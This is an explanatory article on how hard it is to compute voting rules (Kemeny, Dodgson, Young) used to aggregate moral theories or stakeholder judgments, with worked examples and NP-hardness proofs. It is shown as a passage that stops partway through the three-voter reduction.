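# The computational hardness of aggregating moral theories and stakeholder judgments

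## What is being aggregated, and what makes an aggregation rule hard to compute?

Aggregating moral judgments means combining several verdicts about what ought to happen into one that somebody can act on. The verdicts may come from people who disagree, or from moral theories that a single person cannot decide between. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, provides rules for combining them, and computational social choice studies how much computation these rules require. Some of the most admired rules require a great deal, including those named after John Kemeny, Charles Dodgson and H. Peyton Young. No known method finds the outcome of any of these three quickly in every case. This matters for AI design because a system that acts for many people, or under moral uncertainty, needs some way to settle the disagreement.

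### Two settings, one kind of vote

An agent under moral uncertainty has to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Suppose it gives a credence, or degree of belief, of 40% to utilitarianism, which requires bringing about the most welfare overall, 35% to a Kantian theory of duties, and 25% to an ethics of care, which starts from particular relationships. One way to choose an act is to treat the theories as voters. Each theory's ranking of the available acts is its vote, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory.

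A system that serves many people can aggregate their rankings in the same way, or use models to predict those rankings. Each person has a weight of one, so 40 people out of 100 who share a ranking count the same as a theory with 40% credence. In both settings, a voter is whatever supplies a ranking, an option is one of the things ranked, and the profile is the full list of rankings with their weights. A rule may need a different defence in each setting, because people have a claim to fair treatment that theories lack, but the computation is the same.

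"Aggregation" can mean more than voting. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) separates three operations. Its example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to censor a post containing the war photograph "Napalm Girl". One of these operations, value aggregation, combines the morally relevant features of an option into one evaluation. The picture shows a naked child, but it is also a historical document and in the public domain. The result depends on the method. If the system counts favourable features, leaving the post up scores two and censoring it scores one, but if the most decisive feature settles each option's value, both can come out equally bad.

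Uncertainty aggregation deals with doubt, whether about the facts (who will see the post?) or about morality (does dignity outweigh historical memory?). Baum and Slavkovik define it as an expected value,

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c),

where a is an option, c a possible context, v the valuation that a moral theory supplies, and Pr(c, v) the probability that this context and this theory are the right ones. The sum runs over all pairs of context and theory. Social aggregation, which their formal definitions call choice aggregation, starts instead from a profile of rankings and returns the option or options that the group chooses.

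An agent with credences in several theories can therefore either average over the theories, which requires numbers from each of them on a common scale, or treat their rankings as votes, which requires no such numbers. Once the numbers exist, averaging takes little computation. With 20 options, four contexts and three theories, it takes 240 multiplications and some additions. As long as the options are few enough to list, the hard computational problems arise with voting. Baum and Slavkovik insist that voting still commits the designers to moral choices, because somebody must decide whose judgments count, how to elicit them and which rule combines them.

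### Majorities and cycles

Suppose a charity can fund only one programme: malaria nets (A), prison reform (B) or a local night shelter (C). The two invented profiles in the table differ only in how the ethics of care ranks A and B.

| Voter | Weight | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Kantian theory | 35 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Ethics of care | 25 | C, B, A | C, A, B |

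The majority margin of one option over another is the total weight of the voters who prefer it minus the total weight of those who prefer the other. In the first profile, B beats A by 60 to 40, a margin of 20, and beats C by 75 to 25, a margin of 50. An option that beats every other option, as B does here, is called a Condorcet winner. A has the most first places but loses to both B and C. Results like this are one reason many theorists distrust a simple count of first choices.

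In the second profile, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. These results form a majority cycle. Each voter ranks the options consistently, but whichever option the charity picks, a majority prefers another.

Checking for a Condorcet winner is easy. Twenty options make 190 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. The Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules are all Condorcet extensions, meaning that they elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They differ in how they handle cycles. Roughly, Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the voters, Dodgson's for the option that needs the fewest changes to the voters' rankings to beat all others, and Young's for the option that needs the fewest voters removed to do so. Three options have only six possible rankings, so the charity can try them all. With many options, the cycles overlap,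 and resolving one may leave another in place.

### How computer scientists measure difficulty

The standard measure of a problem's difficulty is how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, explains the idea with a salad bar. Somebody who judges 30 ingredients one at a time makes 30 judgments. But ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together, so the combinations must be judged too, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads. Imagining the taste of every salad, at one per second, would take about 34 years.

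The number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the number of options. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, and twenty have 20!, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that examined a billion rankings a second would take under four milliseconds for ten options, about 77 years for twenty, and about 490 million years for twenty-five. These figures are for brute force, and cleverer methods handle twenty options easily. A hardness result concerns whether any method can avoid this kind of growth.

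The number of possible rankings grows explosively with the number of options. More voters take longer to count, but they do not add to the possible rankings. Five options have ten pairs and 120 rankings whether the voters are three moral theories or a million citizens. Even under the Young rule, which searches among groups of voters, a large electorate is less of a problem than it looks, because voters with identical rankings are interchangeable and five options allow at most 120 types of voter. Moral uncertainty usually involves a handful of theories and possibly a great many acts, while a public consultation may have thousands of voters and four proposals, so the consultation is not necessarily the harder problem despite its larger electorate.

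An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer, and computer scientists conventionally call these questions tractable. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes-answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (a clique). Anyone given 300 names can check them quickly, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. A similar voting question is whether some ranking of the options disagrees with the voters' rankings on at most 500 pairs in total.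 The ranking itself is the evidence, and checking it only requires counting the disagreements.

Proving that no such ranking exists seems to require ruling out every candidate. The class coNP, the counterpart of NP, contains the questions whose no-answers have evidence that is quick to check. For example, "Is this ranking the best possible?" is in coNP because a single better ranking proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a comparably short proof of yes that works in general.

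Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another, in polynomial time, so that the two answers always agree. For example, the problem of finding 300 Facebook users of whom no two are friends reduces to the problem of finding a clique. The reduction builds a new network that links exactly those pairs of users who are not friends. Any set of strangers is a clique in this new network, so a fast method for finding cliques would also find sets of strangers quickly.

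A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. It is then at least as hard as all of them, so a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one can reduce a known NP-hard problem to it. For a voting rule, this means turning each instance of, say, the clique problem into an election whose outcome gives the answer. The direction matters because translating elections into clique problems would show only that computing the election outcome is no harder than solving the clique problem.

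Some voting problems are in a still higher complexity class called parallel access to NP, written Θ₂ᵖ. A problem belongs to this class if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of a hypothetical machine that instantly answers any NP question, provided that all the questions are submitted in one batch, before any answers come back. One example is deciding whether the largest clique in one social network is at least as large as the largest clique in another. Finding a large clique in the first network doesn't settle this, because the second may contain a larger one. But the computer could ask the machine whether each network has a clique of each possible size, then compare the answers. Picking the winner of an election can have the same structure, because it requires checking both that a candidate has a good score and that no rival has a better one.

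### Whether P equals NP

NP-hardness rules out a fast general algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe that it is, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), but nobody had settled the question as of 3 December 2026. That day, Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

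Two results from autumn 2026 are easy to confuse with an answer. One concerns 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The task is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this". The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c > 0. In October OpenAI, and shortly afterwards Anthropic, refuted it. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which Fortnow sets out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), grows more slowly than would be possible under the hypothesis, but still faster than any polynomial.

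The voting rules are still NP-hard, because those results never depended on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Some lower bounds on the running time of exact algorithms for hard problems did depend on it, and these have lost their support. In practice, little has changed yet. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, even the better of OpenAI's two versions of the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

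The other result is a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI published separately on 23 November. VP and VNP are algebraic analogues of P and NP that concern what can be computed using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not carry over to P and NP because algebraic circuits, which use only these operations, may be much weaker than ordinary computers, which need not share their limits.

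Experts differ about how soon the P versus NP question will be settled. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and raising it to 96% after the November proofs. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that a proof now felt near. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.

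Whether P equals NP may matter less for voting rules than one would expect. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. It is also possible that P differs from NP and existing software still works well on the cases people care about. NP-hardness concerns the worst-case inputs as their size grows without limit, and a particular election may be far from the worst case.

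### From hard problems to impossible ethics

The idea that ethics might require too much computation is at least two decades old. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) treats hedonism, consequentialism and deontology as strategies for evaluating actions, defines a condition that each must meet, and analyses how much time it takes to meet it. Hedonism was less complex than the other two, which fell into equivalent classes. Reynolds wanted the analysis to bear on eventually building systems that evaluate actions, and argued that computers need not be ethical in the same way as humans.

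Stenseke's study is far broader. It examines problems that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics pose, and finds most of them intractable. The difficulties arise in choosing among combinations of actions, predicting effects from uncertain causes, dealing with other agents who act strategically, and learning. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The word "perfect" matters because the difficulties are greatest where a machine must satisfy a theory's ideal optimally, and Stenseke also discusses the trade-off between optimality and efficiency. A problem that is intractable with one strategy may be tractable with another, or for an agent with more knowledge.

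Stenseke also advances a "moral tractability thesis", which concerns people rather than machines. It holds that if the limits of feasible computation constrain human moral thinking, they also constrain which problems we can reasonably expect followers of a moral theory to solve. The thesis does not single out any method of aggregation.

Reynolds and Stenseke are mainly concerned with what a given moral theory demands of an agent. Combining several theories, or several people, is a further task, and the hardness of the voting rules suggests an argument of its own:

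1. To combine conflicting moral judgments ethically, a machine needs a certain voting rule, such as Kemeny's.
2. Computing the outcome of that rule is NP-hard.
3. A machine that acts in the world must decide quickly.
4. So the machine cannot combine the judgments ethically.

The argument combines a theorem, the NP-hardness result, with the moral claim that ethics requires one particular rule. That claim is very strong because it has to exclude every voting rule that runs in polynomial time, as well as the averaging of values. The demand for speed is plausible in some cases, such as Stenseke's example of a self-driving ambulance, but computing time also depends on how many options the machine has to rank, and with five options even brute force takes almost no time. The conclusion also depends on assuming that a machine fails ethically if it accepts a nearly optimal ranking, or if it uses an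 exact method that is fast on the cases it actually meets but slow on some it will never meet.

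## How do the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules choose?

When there is a majority cycle, the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules measure how far the votes are from each possible clear result and pick the closest. They differ in what counts as a clear result and how they measure the distance.

### The definitions

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959. It treats the votes as data and selects the ranking that represents them best. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings r and s, written d(r, s), is the number of pairs of options that they order differently. The rankings ABC and ACB are at distance 1, and ABC and CBA are at distance 3. The Kemeny cost of a ranking r is the sum of its distances to the voters' rankings,

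K(r) = Σᵢ d(r, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the ranking of voter i. The ranking with the lowest cost wins. To work out the cost, it is enough to go through the pairs of options, count the voters who disagree with r about each pair, and add up the counts. A table of head-to-head results therefore contains all the information that the rule needs.

Charles Dodgson, an Oxford mathematics tutor better known as Lewis Carroll, described the count behind the rule that bears his name in an 1876 pamphlet, *A Method of Taking Votes*. The Dodgson score of an option x is the fewest swaps of neighbouring options, over all the ballots together, that make x the Condorcet winner. Since the fewest swaps that turn one ranking into another equal the Kendall tau distance between them,

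D(x) = min Σᵢ d(rᵢ, qᵢ),

where the minimum runs over all profiles (q₁, …, qₙ) in which x beats every other option. The lowest score wins.

H. Peyton Young's rule, from *Extending Condorcet's Rule* (1977), leaves the ballots alone and removes voters instead. The Young score of x is

Y(x) = max |S|,

where S ranges over the groups of voters among whom x beats every other option. The highest score wins. Young's own definition was slightly different. As Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra explain in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, it counts the voters removed rather than those kept, and x only has to avoid defeat, so ties are allowed.

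A Condorcet winner needs no swaps and no removals, so it wins under Dodgson's and Young's rules. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young 1994) gives a short argument that it also wins under Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking with the least total pairwise disagreement with the individual rankings. Suppose the Condorcet winner x is not at the top of that ranking. Then some option y stands directly above it. Swapping the two changes the order of only that pair, and since a majority prefers x to y, the swap reduces the total disagreement. So the original ranking did not have the least disagreement.

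### One decision under all three rules

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a case called Hiring Decision. Jason, a manager at a sales company, must choose between three applicants and is unsure what matters morally. A is a single mother with no other options for work. B is a recent graduate from a privileged background, with the best qualifications. C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason has 30% credence in a form of virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C; 30% in a non-consequentialist view, based on qualifications, that ranks them B, C, A; and 40% in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B.

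If each 10% of credence is one vote, there are ten votes, split 3, 3 and 4. A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 7 to 3.

| Applicant | Only defeat | Lowest Kemeny cost with this applicant first | Dodgson score | Young score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 7, against C | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 3 to 7, against A | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 to 6, against B | 12 | 2 | 7 |

The ranking CAB disagrees with three voters on C and A, three on A and B, and six on C and B, so its Kemeny score is 12, the lowest of the six possible rankings. ABC and BCA score 14 each, ACB and CBA 16 each, and BAC 18.

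A majority of the ten voters is six. C has four votes against B and can get two more if two of the voters who rank B, C, A swap B and C, so its Dodgson score is two. A is three votes short against C, and B is three short against A. Each missing vote takes one swap, so A and B each score three.

C has a Young score of seven. Four voters prefer C to B and six prefer B to C, so at most three of those six can stay. Removing the three voters who rank A, B, C leaves seven, and C beats both rivals among them. Only three voters prefer A to C, so at most two of the other seven can stay, which gives A a score of five. The same reasoning gives B five. If ties were enough, as in Young's own version, C could keep eight voters, and A and B could keep six each.

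C wins every time because, according to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules all break a cycle at its weakest majority when there are three options, as do several other Condorcet extensions. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested this approach in 1785. MacAskill and colleagues reach the same answer from the intuition that, since the three rankings are rotations of one another, the one with the most credence ought to prevail.

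With four options the rules can disagree. Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule*, gives an example with 29 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | D, A, B, C |
| 8 | B, C, A, D |
| 7 | C, A, B, D |
| 4 | D, C, A, B |

D loses to each of the others by 14 to 15, but it wins under Dodgson's rule because moving it from the bottom to the top of one voter's ballot takes only three swaps and turns all three defeats into victories. C needs four swaps, A five and B seven. D also wins under Young's rule, because removing two of the voters who rank it last is enough to make it beat every other option, while C needs eight removals and the others need more. Kemeny's rule gives the ranking C, A, B, D. It puts last any option that loses to all the others, for the same reason that it puts a Condorcet winner first.

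So anyone who holds that ethical aggregation needs one of these rules has to say which one, and why.

### The axiomatic case for Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule has the strongest theoretical support of the three. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977; journal version 1978) proved that it is the only ranking rule that is neutral, Condorcet and consistent. A neutral rule treats all options alike. A Condorcet rule, in their sense, never places y directly above x when a majority prefers x to y, and allows either order when the two tie. Under a consistent rule, if two separate groups of voters, such as a hospital's doctors and its patients, each arrive at the same ranking of policies, they also arrive at it when they vote together.

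Kemeny's rule is consistent because a ranking's total disagreement with the merged group is the sum of its disagreements with the two groups, so a ranking that minimises both also minimises the sum. It is harder to prove that no other rule meets the conditions. Young and Levenglick first show that the outcome of any rule that meets them can depend only on the majority margins, and then work up from two options to three and more.

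The theorem is about rankings, but an agent that has to act needs only the top option. Young and Levenglick also prove that no Condorcet extension that picks only winners can be consistent. Suppose 21 voters are added to the Hiring Decision, of whom 11 rank the applicants C, B, A and 10 rank them B, C, A. C is the Condorcet winner in this group, by 11 to 10 over B, and C also won the original vote under all three rules. But among all 31 voters B beats C by 16 to 15 and A by 24 to 7, so every Condorcet extension must now elect B. Kemeny's rule still satisfies consistency for rankings, but only because that condition applies when the two groups share a whole ranking, and here their rankings are CAB and CBA. The theorem is therefore a better argument for using Kemeny's rule to publish a ranking than for using it to choose one act.

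In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young gives a second characterisation, based on local independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this property, options next to one another in the final ranking keep their order when the options above or below them drop out. In the Hiring Decision, C stays ahead of A if B withdraws, and A stays ahead of B if C withdraws. If A withdraws, C does not stay ahead of B, because the two are not neighbours in the ranking CAB and B beats C. The property is still useful, because nobody can rearrange the top of a Kemeny ranking by proposing extra options that end up at the bottom.

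### Voters as noisy judges

The other main argument for Kemeny's rule is statistical. Young's illustration is a vote on whether hiring more police, lengthening prison sentences or training ex-convicts would reduce crime most per dollar. There is a correct ranking of these policies, and voters disagree because some of them are mistaken. Suppose that each voter judges each pair of policies correctly with probability p, which is greater than one half, and that all these judgments are independent. If the correct ranking is r, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to

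p^(M − K(r)) × (1 − p)^K(r),

where M is the total number of pairwise judgments, n voters times m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m options. Every extra disagreement between r and the voters multiplies the probability by (1 − p)/p, which is less than one. So the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable is the one with the lowest Kemeny cost.

If Jason's ten votes came from judges who were right 60% of the time, the votes would be 2.25 times as probable if CAB were the correct ranking as if ABC or BCA were. This support is modest, because if all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand, CAB would have only about a 42% chance of being correct. The most probable ranking also may not start with the option most likely to be best. According to Young (1988) in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, the Borda rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option.

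This model treats each ranking as a judge's noisy perception of the truth, which does not fit moral theories well. If a theory is true, its whole ranking is correct, and the agent's credence in the theory already measures how likely that is. In the charity example above, where B was the Condorcet winner, utilitarianism had 40% credence and ranked the programmes A, B, C. By the agent's credences, that ranking was the most likely to be correct. Kemeny's rule returns B, C, A, the ranking of the Kantian theory, which had 35% credence. The justification for that choice cannot be that B, C, A is more likely to be correct.

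The weights do not fit moral theories either, because they depend on how often a voter is right, and a credence in a theory does not measure that. When voters differ in reliability, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). In Young's example of a central bank committee, a member who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. If Jason used his credences of 30% and 40% as values of p, the theories with those credences would get negative weights.

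The model suits people better, provided they are trying to answer the same moral question. It also assumes that their errors are independent, but a thousand people who took a belief from the same church or newspaper do not supply a thousand separate pieces of evidence. When people disagree because their interests differ, as a landlord and a tenant may over rent control, there may be no correct ranking for them to misjudge.

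Young accepts that many disagreements are about values, and defends Kemeny's rule for those cases as a compromise. The rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings, which is a kind of median. Kemeny had left open whether to minimise this total or the sum of the squared distances, which would give a kind of mean. Young argues for the median using an example with 41 voters, of whom 21 rank the options ABC, five BCA, four CAB and 11 CBA. The median is ABC, but the mean is BAC because squaring gives extra influence to the voters furthest from the rest.

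This is probably the better defence for moral theories too, since MacAskill and colleagues also describe the problem of moral uncertainty as one of finding the best compromise, although they reject every Condorcet extension and favour the Borda rule. But the outcome in Young's example is hardly a compromise. The 21 voters who agree with one another get their entire ranking, and the result would be the same if the other 20 had not voted. That may be acceptable when the voters are theories in one person's head, but people who lose every time have grounds for complaint.

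### The defects of Dodgson's rule

No comparable theorem supports Dodgson's rule, and it has several known faults besides electing options that lose to all the others. Brandt shows one of them with 12 voters. Five rank the options A > B > C, four rank them B > C > A, and three rank them C > A > B. A wins with a Dodgson score of two, against three for B and four for C. Now add C′, a near-copy of C that every voter ranks just below it. A has to overtake both C and C′, which takes four swaps, while B still needs three, so B wins. Copies can also change the result under Kemeny's rule. On the same votes, one copy of C produces a tie between A and B, and a second copy makes B win. Copies are a concern when the options are acts, since "donate today" and "donate tomorrow" may be nearly the same act.

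Dodgson's rule can also change its winner when each voter is replaced by three identical copies. In another of Brandt's examples, 12 voters elect A, who needs three swaps, while D needs four. With three copies of each voter, A needs seven swaps and D only six. This happens because D ties with two rivals, and breaking a tie takes one extra vote however large the electorate is, whereas the number of votes needed to reverse a defeat grows with the number of voters. This fault is serious for moral theories because credences have to be converted into votes. Whether 30% becomes three votes or thirty is arbitrary and should not affect what Jason ought to do, although in the Hiring Decision it happens not to. The economist Peter Fishburn suggested a version of the rule that avoids this problem but still has the others.

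An option can even lose because it gains support. Brandt reports an example from Fishburn with 43 voters in which A wins with three swaps. If two voters who rank the options B, A, C, D move A up to first place, C wins instead. B is then directly above C on those two ballots, so C can overtake B with one swap on each rather than two.

Dodgson probably would not have defended the rule. Fishburn named it after him, and Dodgson concluded in the pamphlet that if a cycle persists there ought to be "no election". In one of his examples, with 11 voters, a beats b by 6 to 5, b beats c by 6 to 5, and c beats a by 7 to 4. Dodgson thought that c had the strongest claim if anyone was to be elected, but b and c are each one swap away from beating everyone, so the swap count does not favour c over b.

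Dodgson's rule therefore has the weakest claim of the three to being required by ethics. Brandt also points out that several Condorcet extensions, including ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, avoid all of these faults and run in polynomial time.

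## Why is a Kemeny ranking hard to find, even with three voters?

Of the three rules, Kemeny's has the best theoretical support, so it matters most whether anyone can compute it. Computing the Kemeny score of a given ranking is easy, but finding the ranking with the lowest score is NP-hard. In 2026, Dominik Peters and Péter Madarasi independently proved that this is true even with only three voters.

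### From votes to arrows

We can draw the majority results as a graph with a dot for each option. An arrow runs from x to y if more voters prefer x to y than the reverse, and it is labelled with the majority margin. Jason's ten votes in the Hiring Decision give three arrows: A to B (margin 4), B to C (margin 2), and C to A (margin 4). A ranking goes against an arrow from x to y if it places y above x.

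Suppose that a voters prefer x to y, and that a smaller number, b, prefer y to x. A ranking with x above y disagrees with b voters about this pair. A ranking with y above x disagrees with a voters, and a is b plus the margin. So the pair adds at least b to the cost of every ranking, and it adds the margin as well if the ranking goes against the arrow. Over all pairs, this gives

K(r) = Σ (size of the minority on each pair) + Σ (margins of the arrows that r goes against).

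The first sum is the same for every ranking, as Peters (2026) notes in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, so only the second sum matters in choosing between them. In the Hiring Decision, the minorities add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. The ranking CAB goes against only the arrow from B to C, so its total is 12. ABC goes against the arrow from C to A, and its total is 14.

No ranking can agree with every arrow in a cycle, so every ranking goes against at least one arrow in each cycle. Conversely, if deleting some arrows leaves no cycles, some ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore the same problem as finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose deletion removes every cycle. Graph theorists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem.

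With a single cycle, the solution is to reverse its weakest arrow. Overlapping cycles are harder. Suppose the arrow from X to Y has a margin of 6 and belongs to two cycles, X→Y→P→X and X→Y→Q→X. The arrows from Y to P and from Y to Q have margins of 4, and those from P to X and from Q to X have margins of 8. Reversing the weakest arrow in each cycle overrides a total margin of 8, but reversing the shared arrow breaks both cycles and overrides only 6. This is easy to see with two cycles, but forty options can have as many as 2,660 cycles of length three, plus longer ones, and the best choice in one part of the graph can depend on choices everywhere else.

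### From arrows back to votes

This shows only that a method for solving the feedback arc set problem would also find Kemeny rankings. A hardness proof needs the opposite direction, which requires every network of arrows to come from some set of votes.

David McGarvey showed in 1953 how to find such votes. Each arrow from x to y requires two voters. One ranks x first, y second, and then everything else in some order. The other ranks everything else first, in the reverse of that order, then x, then y. Both prefer x to y, but they disagree about every other pair, so together they produce only that arrow, with a margin of 2. Repeating this for each arrow builds the whole network. Bernard Debord extended the result in 1987 to any margins that are all even or all odd.

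The feedback arc set problem was already known to be NP-hard. McGarvey's construction turns any instance of that problem into an election in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for finding Kemeny rankings would also solve feedback arc set quickly. Peters credits the resulting theorem, that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, to John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick, who published it in 1989.

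### Cycles are the source of the difficulty

If the majority results contain no cycle, a Kemeny ranking places each option above every option it beats by majority. The difficulty must therefore involve cycles. In *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, Zwicker (2018) makes this connection more precise by splitting the majority margins into two parts.

One part of the margin of x over y is the difference between their Borda scores, divided by the number of options. The other part circulates around cycles, like a current in a loop of wire. The charity example from the first section shows both parts. In its first profile, B beats C by 50, C beats A by 20, and B beats A by 20. The Borda scores are 70 for B, −30 for C and −40 for A, which give margins of 33⅓ for B over C, 3⅓ for C over A, and 36⅔ for B over A. The remainder is a cycle with a margin of 16⅔ for B over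 C, for C over A, and for A over B. The full margins contain no majority cycle because the 36⅔ for B over A from the scores exceeds the 16⅔ for A over B from the cycle.

In the second profile, the ethics of care now ranks A above B. This one change doubles the current to 33⅓, which is enough to produce a majority cycle. The Borda rule now gives the ranking B, A, C, while Kemeny's rule gives A, B, C. Zwicker proves that when there is no circulating current, sorting the options by Borda score produces the Kemeny ranking.

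Kemeny's rule belongs to a large family of rules that look for the outcome that agrees best with the margins. Approval voting and the Borda rule are in the same family but are easy to compute. Zwicker attributes the difference to the number of tiers in the outcome. When there are only two, such as one winner above everybody else, any cycle crosses from the upper tier to the lower exactly as often as it crosses back, so the circulating part of the margins cancels out and only the scores count. With three or more tiers it need not cancel, and a full ranking has as many tiers as options.

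An agent that needs to choose only one act can easily find the one with the largest total margin over all the others, which is the Borda winner. Kemeny's rule instead chooses the top act as part of a complete ranking, so the order of the acts further down affects which one comes first.

The number of possible cycles also explains why longer lists are harder. Twenty options have 190 margins, but the part that comes from scores can vary in only 19 independent ways, which leaves 171 for the circulating part.

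Zwicker's own reductions prove hardness for a related rule, not for Kemeny's. That rule combines the judgments of voters who each sort the options into three tiers, such as "strong", "possible" and "unsuitable" for job applicants. Even hidden cycles are enough to make this problem hard. For Kemeny's rule, the argument combines the 1989 theorem with the fact that the rule becomes easy once the circulating part is gone.

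### How few voters are enough?

McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each arrow, so the elections in the 1989 proof need more voters as the number of options grows. The proof therefore left open the case that matters most for moral uncertainty, which has few voters and many options. Computer scientists met the same case when they wanted to combine the results of a handful of search engines, each of which ranks many web pages.

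A Kemeny ranking is easy to find for two voters of equal weight. An arrow appears only where both agree, so there can be no cycle, and either voter's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Three voters can produce a cycle, but they cannot produce every pattern of arrows. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the smallest pattern without ties that three voters cannot produce has eight options. No fixed number of voters can produce every pattern. With m options, k voters can vote in at most (m!)^k ways, but there are 2^(m(m−1)/2) ways to direct an arrow between every two options, which is a larger number when m is large. A hardness proof for few voters can therefore use only patterns that so few voters can produce.

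Cynthia Dwork and colleagues found such a proof for four voters in 2001. It contained a small error, which Therese Biedl and colleagues corrected in 2009. Bachmeier and colleagues give a short version. They put a new option e in the middle of each arrow in a network, so that a → b becomes a → e → b. Any cycle that used the old arrow now uses both halves, and reversing either half breaks it, so the minimum number of reversals needed to break every cycle stays the same.

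Two voters can produce all the halves of the form a → e. The first lists the original options in order, each followed by the new options on its outgoing arrows. The second reverses both the order of the original options and the order of the new options listed after each one. The two voters then agree only that each original option belongs above the new options on its own outgoing arrows. Another pair produces the halves e → b in the same way, but places the new options just above the original option their arrows lead to.

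The result extends to six voters, eight voters and so on, because two more voters with exactly opposite rankings add the same number of disagreements to every ranking. It does not extend to odd numbers, because the network with new options in the middle of its arrows has many tied pairs, and an odd number of voters can't produce ties. With an odd number, an arrow joins every two options, as in a round-robin tournament where every match has a winner.

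In 1992, Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen asked whether the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it is, and Vincent Conitzer soon found a more direct proof. Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven voters can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore NP-hard for every odd number of voters from seven up, which left only three and five unsettled. Improving the same construction would not settle the three-voter case, because three voters cannot produce some of Conitzer's tournaments.

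### How three rankings can hide a hard problem

Peters built a new kind of tournament for the proof, which is a reduction from MAX CUT, a well-known NP-complete problem. Given a network of points, some joined by edges, the task is to divide the points into a left group and a right group so that at least k edges are cut, meaning that they run between the groups. In a triangle, for example, the best division cuts two of the three edges.

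Each point of the network becomes six blocks of options, A to F. The arrows run from earlier letters to later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B, and F beats C. These exceptions create cycles, including D → A → B → D, E → B → C → E and F → C → D → F. No two of these three cycles share an arrow, so every ranking goes against at least three arrows. Of the 720 possible orders of the six letters, only ABCDEF and DAEBFC go against just three. Peters uses ABCDEF to mean that the point is in the left group and DAEBFC to mean the right group.

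For this to work, a ranking must never gain by using some other order. Each block therefore contains M options, for some very large M. An arrow between two blocks stands for M² arrows between options, so going against a fourth arrow means going against at least M² more arrows between options, which is more than a ranking could avoid elsewhere. An earlier theorem by Conitzer shows that breaking up the blocks never helps either. Arrows also run from each point's blocks to those of all later points, which fixes the order of the points.

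Each edge of the network then becomes two single options, ℓ and r. Among the blocks of the edge's first endpoint, only A beats ℓ. If that endpoint is in the left group, its blocks are in the order ABCDEF, and placing ℓ between A and B agrees with all the arrows. If it is in the right group, the order is DAEBFC, and no position for ℓ agrees with them all. At the second endpoint, every block except F beats ℓ, so ℓ fits between E and F in the left order but has no perfect position in the right order. The arrows for r similarly fit the right order better than the left.

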